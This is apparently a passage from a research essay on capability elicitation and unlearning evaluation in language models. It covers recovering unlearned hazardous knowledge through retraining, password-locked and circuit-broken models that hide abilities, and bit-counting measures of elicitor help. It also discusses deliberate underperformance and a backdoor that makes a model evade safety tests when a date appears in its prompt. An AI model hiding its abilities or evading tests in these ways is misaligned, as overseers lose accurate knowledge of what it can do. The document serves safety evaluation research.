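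They also taught the model the invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. RMU again failed to remove most of the information, but with the other two methods the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. They suspect that facts learned in fine-tuning are shallower and easier to remove than facts from pre-training. An earlier version of this dataset accidentally included a few names twice, with different birthdays, and this small flaw was enough for retraining to recover the information.

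A low score on V does not prove that the facts are gone, since a model might hide each one in a different way. To test how well retraining recovers selectively hidden facts, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers. They then froze that half, so the facts stayed in the weights, and trained the second half to hide some birthdays while still giving others. This cut accuracy on the hidden birthdays to 35%, and retraining brought it back up to 83%.

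### Facts that only look independent

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found a case in which the assumption fails. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions from an existing dataset about 200 fictitious authors. Their model, Phi-1.5, was older than the dataset, so it could not have known anything about these people. Yet training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the others. They attribute this to spurious correlations in the dataset. There are ten questions per author, so unless the split kept authors apart, the model may also have been tested on authors it had learned about in training.

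Question-writing habits could have the same effect. Suppose the correct option is the longest one in 60% of the questions. A model that learns this goes from 25% to 60% on questions about people it has never heard of. The pattern takes only a few bits to state, but it applies to every test question. Evaluators can correct for this by giving the same training to a control model that can't know the facts, as Deeb and Roger did, and crediting the tested model's weights only with the gain beyond the control model's.

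It is easier to defend the claim that training data are independent of a test when the two are further apart in content. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and others in which unlearning with RMU lowered a model's score on a test of hazardous biology from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five samples from outside the forgotten material raised the score to 62.4%, though five samples can't contain the answers to a test of nearly 1,300 questions.

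Newer studies have found similar effects. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), the three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 got none of the forgotten questions right after unlearning. Training it on a tenth of them raised its accuracy on the rest to over 60% in the worst case, and most of the unlearned models also recovered some knowledge after training on 1,000 general instructions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that training on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics, brings back some forgotten knowledge, though less than training on the same subject does. Material on the same subject may be better at bringing back forgotten knowledge, or it may teach some of the answers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) and *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) use Deeb and Roger's test to judge new unlearning methods.

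Feng and colleagues also counted bits to argue that a prompt can break the design. Łucki and others had searched for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each question, raised an unlearned model's score on the biology test to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimate that the answers the model got right amount to about 1,430 bits, and that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500, so the string could have contained them. The first figure is too high, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right, and the shortest code that gets 55% right needs only about 380 bits.

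A string can contain less information about the answers than it has room for. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers hold less than 20 bits, so they provided little information about the other answers. But the search also favoured strings that made the unlearned model's internal activity resemble that of the original model, which could answer the questions, so some information about the answers may have entered the string that way.

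Feng and colleagues tried to show that a string of text can carry knowledge of a test into a model. They trained a model on the whole test until it had memorized it, then used that model and seven questions to find a string that raised the original, untrained model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string inserted knowledge, but a string that helped the model use what it already knew would have had the same effect. They recommend that evaluators declare an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. This amounts to counting bits when it is unclear whether the training data are independent of the test questions.

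### Models that hide a known ability

Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains the password, so a tester can check an elicitation method against a known answer. The researchers withheld the password and tried several kinds of help, using problems that were not in the test.

| What the elicitor had | Amount used | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
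| Good solutions in programming and mathematics | One was often enough for most of it, and 512 were little better than four | Close to full |
| Good critiques of faulty code | Few | Well short of full |
| Correct answers to a multiple-choice exam | A few hundred | Most |
| Solutions by a weaker model, Llama-7B | Any number | Better than Llama-7B, often far from full |
| Only a verdict of right or wrong on the model's own attempts | Up to about 32,000 attempts | Most in programming and critiques, much less in mathematics |

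The shortfall on critiques is probably due to the demonstrations, because reinforcement learning had raised the hidden ability above what the reference critiques could teach. The method in the last row worked only if the locked model sometimes gave a correct answer by chance, and in mathematics the weak model that the locked model imitated almost never did.

At half a bit per token, a 400-token program takes 200 bits, while 300 multiple-choice answers take at most 600, so one written solution can contain at least a third as much information as a few hundred exam answers. Greenblatt and colleagues also suggest that written answers are more informative and harder to memorize.

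Their experiments across subjects come closest to the independent design. They locked one model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on 512 demonstrations from only one of them. This usually recovered about as much as training on both. Training on one subject in the exam also often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Solved mathematics problems contain almost no information about how to write a particular program, so most of the recovered programming ability must have come from the weights. In two of the four tasks, training on a few of the weak model's poor answers slightly improved performance. This effect was too small to explain the main results, but it shows that training can unlock an ability without good examples of it.

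Researchers could also use these models to calibrate a count of bits. The default password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", has 49 characters, or roughly 50 bits at one bit per character. A short program that adds it to each prompt would unlock the ability, so an estimate that such a model needs 1,000 bits of help would be about twenty times too high, not counting the length of the program. No published study appears to have checked a bit count this way. *Bits That Count* planted skills in models and found that they then needed less information to perform well, but this tests only whether the count moves in the right direction, not whether it is accurate.

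Calibration on locked models might still underestimate how hard it is to unlock naturally hidden abilities. In a toy task, models trained from the start to hide an ability needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that a naturally hidden ability may be less prominent in the network than one researchers have just trained.

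### When training fails to recover an ability

A gain on independent questions is good evidence that the weights contained the answers, but the lack of a gain is weak evidence that they did not. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on Mistral models that hide an ability. Some hid it behind a password, and others were circuit-broken, meaning that training had disrupted their internal activity on the hidden subject. The table gives accuracy for the base version of Mistral.

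| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 26.8% |
| Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter | 39.2% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28.2% | 58.4% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 15.6% | 0.0% |

Putting five examples in the prompt worked best of these methods for one model and was among the worst for the other. Fine-tuning did poorly on the password-locked model, unlike in the experiments of Greenblatt and colleagues, and its results varied widely between runs. Someone who had tried only fine-tuning would have concluded that the password-locked model knew much less than it did.

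The format of the training data can also hide an ability. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to choose chess moves. Some prompts gave the game so far as one block of standard notation, while others gave each move as a separate message in a conversation. Before fine-tuning, wording and format both affected how often the model made illegal moves. Fine-tuning largely removed the differences due to wording, but models trained on separate messages still made clearly more illegal moves than models trained on the same games in a single block. None of the fine-tuned models matched a sister model designed to continue text, which made illegal moves in only about 0.1% to 0.25% of positions.

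The post argues that a model's performance after fine-tuning in one format does not limit what another elicitor could get from it with a different format. Its title now makes a narrower claim than the original, after a reader objected that the result might be specific to GPT-3.5 and chess. The same reader noted that more training might have closed the gap, and that GPT-3.5 had probably seen a huge amount of chess in the notation that worked best. That exposure would explain the result, but a tester who had used only the other format would still have underestimated the model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists other ordinary reasons elicitation can fail, such as a model doing better with strategies no human would demonstrate, or fine-tuning needing more examples than the tester has.

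Feng and colleagues found that the test format also matters. The 100-token string raised accuracy to 53.9% when they scored the model by the option letter to which it gave the highest probability, but only to 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. A gain in one format is therefore evidence of knowledge the model can use in that format, and may not carry over to what a user would ask for.

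### Why skills are harder to test than facts

Deeb and Roger say their method doesn't cover capabilities such as coding, because a skill is hard to divide into parts that share no information. If a tester trains a model on 600 long-division exercises and tests it on 150 others, no exercise gives away the answer to another, but the same method solves all of them. If the model's score rises, the training may have taught it the method rather than drawn out an ability it already had. Deeb and Roger removed questions that test skills from their hazardous-knowledge set, including ones that ask for the output of a piece of code.

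A tester could give the same training to a second model that lacks the skill and compare the two. This second model has to match the first in general competence, since *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* found that more competent models need less data to learn a skill their training had withheld. A weaker model would learn more slowly, and the difference would look like a hidden skill in the first. Researchers who control pre-training can build a good match, but an outside tester usually can't.

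Another approach is to make the training set too small to teach the skill. *thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* describes training OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to evaluate tweets, using 256 tweets labelled as positive or negative examples. These examples make the task clear to a person but are far too few to train a network from random weights. The labels hold at most 256 bits, so this argument again depends on counting information. It also uses the wrong baseline, because GPT-4o-mini can already read and follow instructions and may need far fewer examples than an untrained network to learn something new.

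## Does the count tell teaching from unlocking?

An elicitor's help can be counted in three ways, and the counts can differ greatly. The supplied bits are everything the elicitor sends, and the task-relevant bits are the part about how to solve the task. The absorbed bits are what a model takes in from training on the help and can use on new questions from the same task. Donoway and colleagues estimate these with excess description length (EDL). Having three counts complicates the seemingly natural inference that a model already had an ability if a few bits of help are enough, and was taught it if success takes millions.

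| What the elicitor does | Supplied bits | Task-relevant bits | Bits absorbed if used for training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types a random password that opens a hidden skill | 128 | 0 | 0 | Unlocking |
| Tells a model that can only guess that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 | Teaching |
| Pastes 50 pages of French grammar into the prompt of a model fluent in French | about 150,000 | thousands | about 0 | Neither |
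| Sends a short prompt to a model that learned the skill last month | about 50 | a few | about 0 | Unlocking now, teaching last month |

Supplying the password takes more bits than teaching some lessons. If an elicitor randomly shuffles the names of twenty categories, telling the model the new names takes 61 bits, which no model could have known beforehand. With a budget of 100 bits, a model that has to learn the shuffled names passes, while a model that only needs the password fails. Doubling the password's length would raise the locked model's count further without changing what it can do. The password has no task-relevant bits because the developer drew it at random, and would have drawn the same string if the answer to every question had been different. A tester can check the relevance of other kinds of help by asking whether they too would have been the same if the answers had been different.

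The one-bit hint misleads in the opposite direction. Suppose the question is whether 2^61 − 1 is prime. It is, and a tester who types "yes" has done the whole task with one bit, which is within any budget. The count is small only because the question has two possible answers. The difference version of the rule still gives the model no credit, because the question also needs just one bit without the model. The threshold version gives the right answer only with its extra condition that the task be hard without the model.

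In the grammar lesson, most of the supplied bits come from the wording. A model fluent in French already knows the rules, but it can't predict which sentences the author chose to illustrate them, so the lesson's 150,000 characters may still take about one bit each to encode. The lesson is relevant to translation but teaches this model nothing new. The shortest successful program leaves it out, so the true number of bits the model needs doesn't include it. An elicitor who never tries the test without the lesson will still report that the model needed about 150,000 bits. Rerunning the test without the lesson would correct the mistake.

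The fourth case looks like a loophole, since a developer can make any skill appear latent by teaching it shortly before the test. But teaching and unlocking describe what an intervention does to a particular set of weights. The weights did contain the skill on the day of the test, so "unlocking" is the right word for what the tester did. To find out what the developer did, someone has to count again from an earlier set of weights. The two counts are connected, because a program that starts from the earlier weights can rebuild the later ones and then do whatever the tester did:

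bits needed before post-training ≤ bits that describe the post-training + bits needed after it + a small constant

Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove the special case in which there is no earlier model. They estimate that post-training Olmo3-7B cut the bits an elicitor needs for a near-best score in school mathematics from about five million to about 10,000. The developer's post-training data for the Olmo3 models came to 180 gigabytes, or 1.4 trillion bits, so by this estimate less than one bit in 250,000 went towards school mathematics. The five million and 10,000 figures are both upper bounds on program length, so the difference between them is only rough.

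### Information against computation

Anyone with a computer can work out whether 2^61 − 1 is prime, so in one sense the tester who typed "yes" supplied no information and only saved the model some work. The plain count leaves out this kind of help because it doesn't measure how long a program runs.

The definition of task complexity sets no limit on how long a program can run, which caps the credit a model can earn for playing chess. A program that plays perfectly needs only the rules and an instruction to follow every line of play to its end, which might take 10,000 bits. There are roughly 10^44 legal positions, so a machine that looked at a billion billion of them every second would need more than 200 million times the age of the universe to see each one once. But because the program would eventually finish, no model can earn more than those 10,000 bits for playing chess. A network that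 beats every grandmaster would get hardly more credit than one that had only learned the rules, since a short program could get the rules from the second network and do the searching itself.

Other tasks that people find hard have the same problem. A program can check every possible proof in order, so it will find a proof of any theorem that has one. A short program can also break most codes by trying every key.

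The elicitor's help can disappear from the count in the same way. Suppose a task requires the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number, and the elicitor tells the model one of them. Typing the factor takes 1,024 bits, but a short program could find it from the number alone, given enough time, so the shortest code for it takes almost no bits. The model is then credited with a result that the elicitor supplied and that no known computer could work out. The same reasoning removes the 128-bit password from the count. A short program can try every possible string until one changes how the model behaves, so without a time limit a locked model needs hardly more help than an open one. By this standard, publishing a model's weights in encrypted form would count as releasing the model.

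One repair is to count only programs that finish within a stated number of steps, which is called time-bounded complexity. If the limit is the time the network takes to choose a move, the brute-force chess program no longer qualifies, and the number of bits needed for chess without a model rises to the length of the shortest program that plays well at that speed. The password takes 128 bits again, and the prime factor takes about 1,024.

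With this repair, every figure depends on the time limit. The model gets no credit if the limit is too short to run the network, and almost none if it is long enough for brute force. Its credit is largest somewhere in between, but there is no obvious reason to choose that point. The guarantee about different machines also weakens, because a program runs more slowly under emulation and may exceed a limit it met before.

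It also matters whether the limit covers preparation. If it applies only to the time spent on each question, a program can train for a million years before the first question. Even with a realistic limit on preparation, strong chess takes few bits to supply, because a short program can play against itself and train a network on the results. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached a superhuman level this way in 2017 without studying any human games. A short program couldn't regenerate a model's knowledge of French this way, because the vocabulary can't be derived from a short list of rules.

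The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed measuring a program by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so each doubling of the time counts as one more bit. This works well for the password, because searching 2^128 strings adds 128 bits, as many as typing the password in. It does little for chess, where visiting 10^44 positions adds only about 150 bits to a 10,000-bit program.

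### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, limit the observer instead of the program. They begin with a set of predictors, V, that the observer can use, such as all the networks of a certain size. For an answer Y and some help X, they define:

- H_V(Y) = the lowest average codelength of the answer that any predictor in V reaches without the help;
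- H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average codelength that any predictor in V reaches with it;
- usable information from X to Y = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

The set V of predictors available to the observer must include the option of ignoring the help, so usable information is never negative. It is zero if the help is unrelated to the answer. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If the observer can use only the model under test, with or without the help, usable information is the average movement of that model's predictions. The information in a hint and the movement it causes are therefore the same measurement for two different observers.

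In ordinary information theory, processing data can't add information to it. Xu and colleagues show that this isn't true of usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information for an observer with unlimited computing power, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing until somebody deciphers the message, so deciphering it creates usable information. This answers the argument by Pimentel and colleagues that a network's representation can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. Suppose an observer who can only count the pieces on a chessboard has to say which of two moves is better. The position determines the answer, which is worth one bit, but this observer gets perhaps 0.1 bits from it. If a strong network's evaluation of both moves gives the observer 0.9 bits, the network has made another 0.8 bits usable and can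 get credit for them.

Usable information also depends on direction. Multiplying two primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so the primes give an observer with limited computing power far more usable information about the product than the product gives about them.

The drawback is that the answer depends on the observer, and a more powerful observer may get more or less information from the same help. For example, the hint in cipher that narrowed the remainder of a division to two numbers gives no information to a reader who can neither decipher nor divide, 9 bits to one who can decipher but not divide, and none to one who can divide. A stronger set of predictors never raises either codelength, but the difference between the two can grow or shrink.

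The choice of observer also affects how accurate the measurement is. Xu and colleagues prove that the typical error of an estimate from samples shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. The guarantee is weaker for richer sets of predictors, which can overfit, but a very simple set may fail to capture the connection at all.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the measure can be negative for a single case, when a model would have done better without the input. The paper also warns against averaging the values over part of a dataset and calling the result that part's usable information, because the predictor learned from a different mixture of cases. A tester who wanted the figure for only the dangerous questions in an exam would have to refit the predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses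 the measure to compare the representations of two networks, where the choice of predictors controls how powerful the connection between them may be.

A tester who measures usable information therefore has to specify an observer, just as one who measures time-bounded complexity has to specify a time limit. This may be an advantage for estimating risk, because a particular adversary has a budget and a computer, whereas "what the model can do" doesn't specify who is using the model.

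### Two kinds or one scale

Donoway and colleagues treat teaching and unlocking as distinct regimes of learning, where EDL per example falls steadily in one and rises at first in the other. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be before adaptation counts as superficial. Both positions could be right, because the shape of a learning curve could separate teaching from unlocking even if no number of bits did. But the shape seems to depend on something other than whether the weights already contained the ability.

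Suppose an elicitor teaches a model one random 128-bit number. If the model learns it from a single example, the first label takes 128 bits to encode and the later ones take none. Total EDL stays at 128 bits, so EDL per example falls from the start, as expected for unlocking, even though the number was nowhere in the weights. Conversely, if a model had 100 hidden facts, each behind its own lock, and each training example opened one lock, EDL per example would rise just as it does when a model learns 100 new facts. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one locked subject often unlocks others, so separate locks may be rare in practice. But the curves seem to show how many independent pieces the training has to deliver, whether those pieces are new or locked.

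Most real tasks probably mix the two. Combining two of Donoway and colleagues' toy models illustrates such a mixture. Suppose a task involves an answer format worth 4 bits and 100 separate facts worth 5 bits each. Two models can already produce the format and pick it up from four examples, but one knows none of the facts and the other knows 90.

| Training examples | EDL per example, no facts known | EDL per example, 90 facts known |
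|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.10 | 2.01 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 1.06 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 0.21 |
| 179 | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The first model's curve falls while the model learns the format, then rises as it learns the facts. The second model's curve falls throughout, even though that model is taught ten missing facts, worth 50 bits. The contribution of those facts still rises and falls, but it is too small to show above the effect of the format. If the number of known facts increased gradually from none to 90, the rise would shrink until it vanished, so in this toy model there is no point at which teaching turns into unlocking.

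The best evidence that teaching and unlocking are two distinct kinds is Donoway and colleagues' experiment, in which teaching a skill beforehand turned the teaching pattern into the unlocking pattern. But they compared only a model that had the preparatory lesson with one that didn't. If researchers gave different copies of a model a tenth of the lesson, two tenths, and so on, the information each copy needed might drop suddenly at some point or decline steadily. A sudden drop would be good evidence for two kinds.

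Researchers could also survey several hundred tasks, estimating the bits that one model needs to reach the same relative score on each, and see whether the estimates form two clusters with a gap between them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured four tasks, which is too few to tell. The two awkward cases are also worth testing directly, by teaching models single random facts and by planting skills behind many separate locks. If the random facts showed the unlocking pattern, nobody could rely on that pattern alone to tell teaching from unlocking.

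### Triggers in the study of innateness

Philosophers have asked this question about people since Plato. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates brings an untaught slave boy to a geometrical result by asking him questions, and takes this as evidence that the boy had the knowledge all along. In 1975 Stephen Stich drew on this to distinguish a trigger, which helps bring a belief about, from teaching, which supplies its content. *Nature and Nurture in Cognition* (Khalidi 2002) develops the idea into an account on which a capacity is innate to the extent that it would appear in response to surroundings that contain much less information than the capacity itself.

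Most of Khalidi's evidence comes from animals. Flycatchers reared in isolation sing the same song as those reared in the wild. Rats reared in darkness avoid a cliff the first time they see one. He imagines three species of bird. The first doesn't develop its song in isolation, the second does unless it is deaf, and the third does even when deaf. He ranks the third species' song as the most innate and the first's as the least. This is close to ranking models by how little help they need, and Khalidi also concludes that innateness is a matter of degree.

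Khalidi's later paper, *Innate Cognitive Capacities*, compares innateness with fragility. An object may break when a hammer hits it but survive a fall, so it is fragile relative to one test and not the other. Similarly, a bird's song can be innate relative to isolation but not relative to deafness. Testers could describe hidden abilities this way. Five worked examples in the prompt recovered most of what a password-locked Mistral model knew and much less from a circuit-broken one, while fine-tuning did the opposite. Whether an ability is "latent" then depends on which kind of help the tester has in mind.

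Khalidi says that when an animal develops a capacity in rich surroundings, it remains open whether the capacity is innate, because the animal might have developed it in poorer surroundings too. For the same reason, a successful prompt gives only an upper bound on the bits a model needs. If an animal fails even in rich surroundings, he concludes that the capacity isn't innate, since poorer surroundings would hardly do better. That step is unsafe for language models, because more help can work less well, as fine-tuning did on the locked Mistral model.

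Khalidi chooses not to measure any of this in bits. One reason is that ordinary information theory counts anything that reliably varies with the outcome, and many features of an animal's surroundings do so without giving it information relevant to the capacity. The password is an example, since performance depends on it completely but it contains nothing about the task. His other reason is that researchers can already compare rich and poor surroundings without numbers. This is less true of language models, whose testers often disagree about whether a given prompt is rich or poor. It is also easier to list everything that reaches a model during a test than everything that reaches a growing bird.

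Stich's objection about innate beliefs also applies to counting bits. Beliefs formed by generalizing contain more than the evidence behind them. Someone who has seen a few hundred sunrises believes that the sun will always rise, and nobody thinks this makes the belief innate. Similarly, a model that learns a rule from ten labels can apply it to endless new questions, so its answers always contain more than the help it received. Counting the length of the rule, rather than the number of answers that follow from it, mostly solves this problem. "Say yes if the number is divisible by seven" settles infinitely many cases, but a program for it is very short, so a model that learns it from ten labels doesn't get unlimited credit. The count still credits the learner with whatever made the rule easy to guess. If the learner was inclined to try simple rules first, that inclination is why the few bits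 in the labels were enough.

The slave boy may not be a good example of triggering. Khalidi points out that Socrates asks leading questions, introduces new concepts and gives indispensable hints. Most of the help was in the questions, which EDL leaves out because it counts only the labels. If the boy's short replies were the labels in a training set, EDL would attribute very little of the geometry to Socrates.

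Khalidi hopes that measuring information will avoid a problem with other ways of dividing credit between nature and nurture, but the result still depends on the choice of comparison. Whether genes or soil matter more to a corn plant's height depends on which other plants a researcher compares it with, and there are no "height particles" to count. Khalidi argues that for mental capacities a researcher can compare the information going in directly with what comes out. Yet in Voita and Titov's experiment, the random upper layers changed the credit due to a trained network from 274 kilobits to 64.

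Some critics would abandon the word "innate". As Khalidi recounts, the philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that it combines three ideas, that a trait is hard to change, that it is typical of a species and that development is meant to produce it, and that scientists infer one from another without evidence. "Latent" can cause similar confusion, because people use it for an ability that takes few bits to bring out, for one that came from pre-training, and for one that might surface unprompted. A skill that a developer taught last month takes few bits to bring out but didn't come from pre-training, and a skill behind a 128-bit password will almost certainly never surface by accident.

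### Switches and instructions in biology

Biologists distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones. Calcott (2017) explains in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* that the presence of one protein can set off the formation of an entire body part. The protein permits the process but doesn't specify the form of the result. Calcott tries to make the distinction precise with a measure of how specific a cause is to its effect.

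That work builds on *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015), which proposes measuring a cause's specificity as the mutual information between the states a researcher could set the cause to and the effects that follow. A protein that is either present or absent can have at most 1 bit of specificity, however elaborate the resulting body part. Three letters of coding DNA, set at random, determine which amino acid comes next in a protein, or where the protein ends, and have about 4.2 bits. A gene for a protein of 300 amino acids can therefore have more than 1,000 bits.

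Applied to elicitation, this measure correctly handles the case that the plain count got wrong. A model with a password can behave in only two ways, locked or unlocked, so the password has at most 1 bit of specificity, whether it is 128 bits long or a thousand. The shuffled category names have 61 bits, because each of the 2.4 billion billion possible orders makes the model give different answers. By this standard, the password is a permissive cause and the list of names is an instructive one. A tester could run the same comparison on any prompt by altering its content and checking whether the answers change to match.

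Griffiths and colleagues show that specificity isn't well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. If the protein is present in half of all cells, its specificity can be one bit, but if it is present in 99% of them, its specificity is at most 0.08 bits. Hints have the same problem, because nobody knows how likely an elicitor was to send each alternative. In the password example, a tester who typed random strings would almost never unlock the model, so the measured specificity would be close to zero.

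A single measurement may also not be enough. On one yes-or-no question, typing "yes" or "no" completely controls the answer, which is 1 bit, and a password that turns the skill on or off can have 1 bit too. Repeating the test on 1,000 questions separates them, because the same password works for every question but each question needs its own hint. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) argues, in the context of biology, that Calcott's measure misses one sense of specificity and that two measures are needed together to tell permissive causes from instructive ones.

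Biologists also disagree about whether any type of cause is inherently instructive. Griffiths and colleagues raised several problems for the view that genes are more specific than other mechanisms, such as alternative splicing, in which a cell joins the pieces of a gene's message in different ways to make different proteins. Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, replies that these problems can be solved. The dispute is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning always instructs and prompting always permits, since fine-tuning on one example can unlock a capability the model already has, and a prompt containing a dictionary can supply a vocabulary.

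### The price of a capability and its origin

A safety team may not need to know whether the help taught the model an ability or unlocked one it already had. A thief who can get a dangerous result from a stolen model with 300 bits of help can do so in either case. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, and the definition doesn't mention where the ability came from. Evaluators choose the measure, build a similar but safer task, get the best performance they can on it, and extrapolate from the result.

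Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. In "human-bounding" elicitation, a red team (people the developer asks to attack its own system) stands in for the people who might misuse the model. The result is reliable if the red team is at least as capable as those people, for example if 100 full-time contractors stand in for a few lone terrorists. It doesn't matter whether the red team unlocked a capability or taught it to the model, as long as the attackers could have done the same. Subtracting the red team's help in this case would make the model look safer than it is.

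The number of bits is a poor guide to how hard a capability is for an attacker to unlock. The mathematics training set that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used has about 30 million bits, and anyone can download it in seconds, whereas an attacker may never obtain a 128-bit password that only the developer knows. An estimate of the difficulty should therefore count only what the attacker can't easily get, and it should assume the attacker takes the easiest route. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of a password-locked model's ability with one good demonstration, so the password gives little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can train them.

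For decisions about releasing a model's weights, Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose the difference version of the rule. They can't measure the difference yet, because that requires an estimate of how many bits a dangerous task needs without the model. Without a time limit, the difference could also make a dangerous model look harmless to release. A short program can break most codes eventually, so a model that broke them in minutes would get almost no credit.

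A developer could avoid both problems by using the best model that is already public as the baseline and limiting both models to the same computing time. The developer would then estimate how many fewer bits of help an attacker needs with the new model than with the public one. The figure for each model would still be an upper bound, but researchers could search for short programs in the same way for both, so some of the errors should cancel out.

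After a model is released, an ability can quickly become easier to bring out. One skilled person can publish a six-megabyte adapter (48 million bits), and everyone else can then use the ability without knowing how to elicit it. Redwood Research doubts that a developer could find a red team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, so it proposes repeating the evaluations as elicitation methods improve. This is useful only while the developer still controls the weights.

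Where an ability came from matters much more for the other purpose, "generalization-bounding" elicitation. Here evaluators want to know how badly a model might behave if something in ordinary use, rather than an attacker, sets off dangerous behaviour. Suppose they train a model to evade safety tests whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success would show very little about what the original model might do. Evaluators can make the training tasks less like the test, but a model that deliberately underperforms might then underperform only on the test.

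Bits help here because they indicate how often ordinary requests would supply the help by accident. If one request in 2^15 contains a cue that sets off the behaviour, a service with a million requests a day will set it off about 30 times a day. A random 128-bit password will, in practice, never turn up by chance. If evaluators had to supply millions of bits of training to produce a behaviour, and shorter help reliably failed, ordinary requests are very unlikely to produce it, unless the model can find the missing material itself, for instance by reading documents during a long task.
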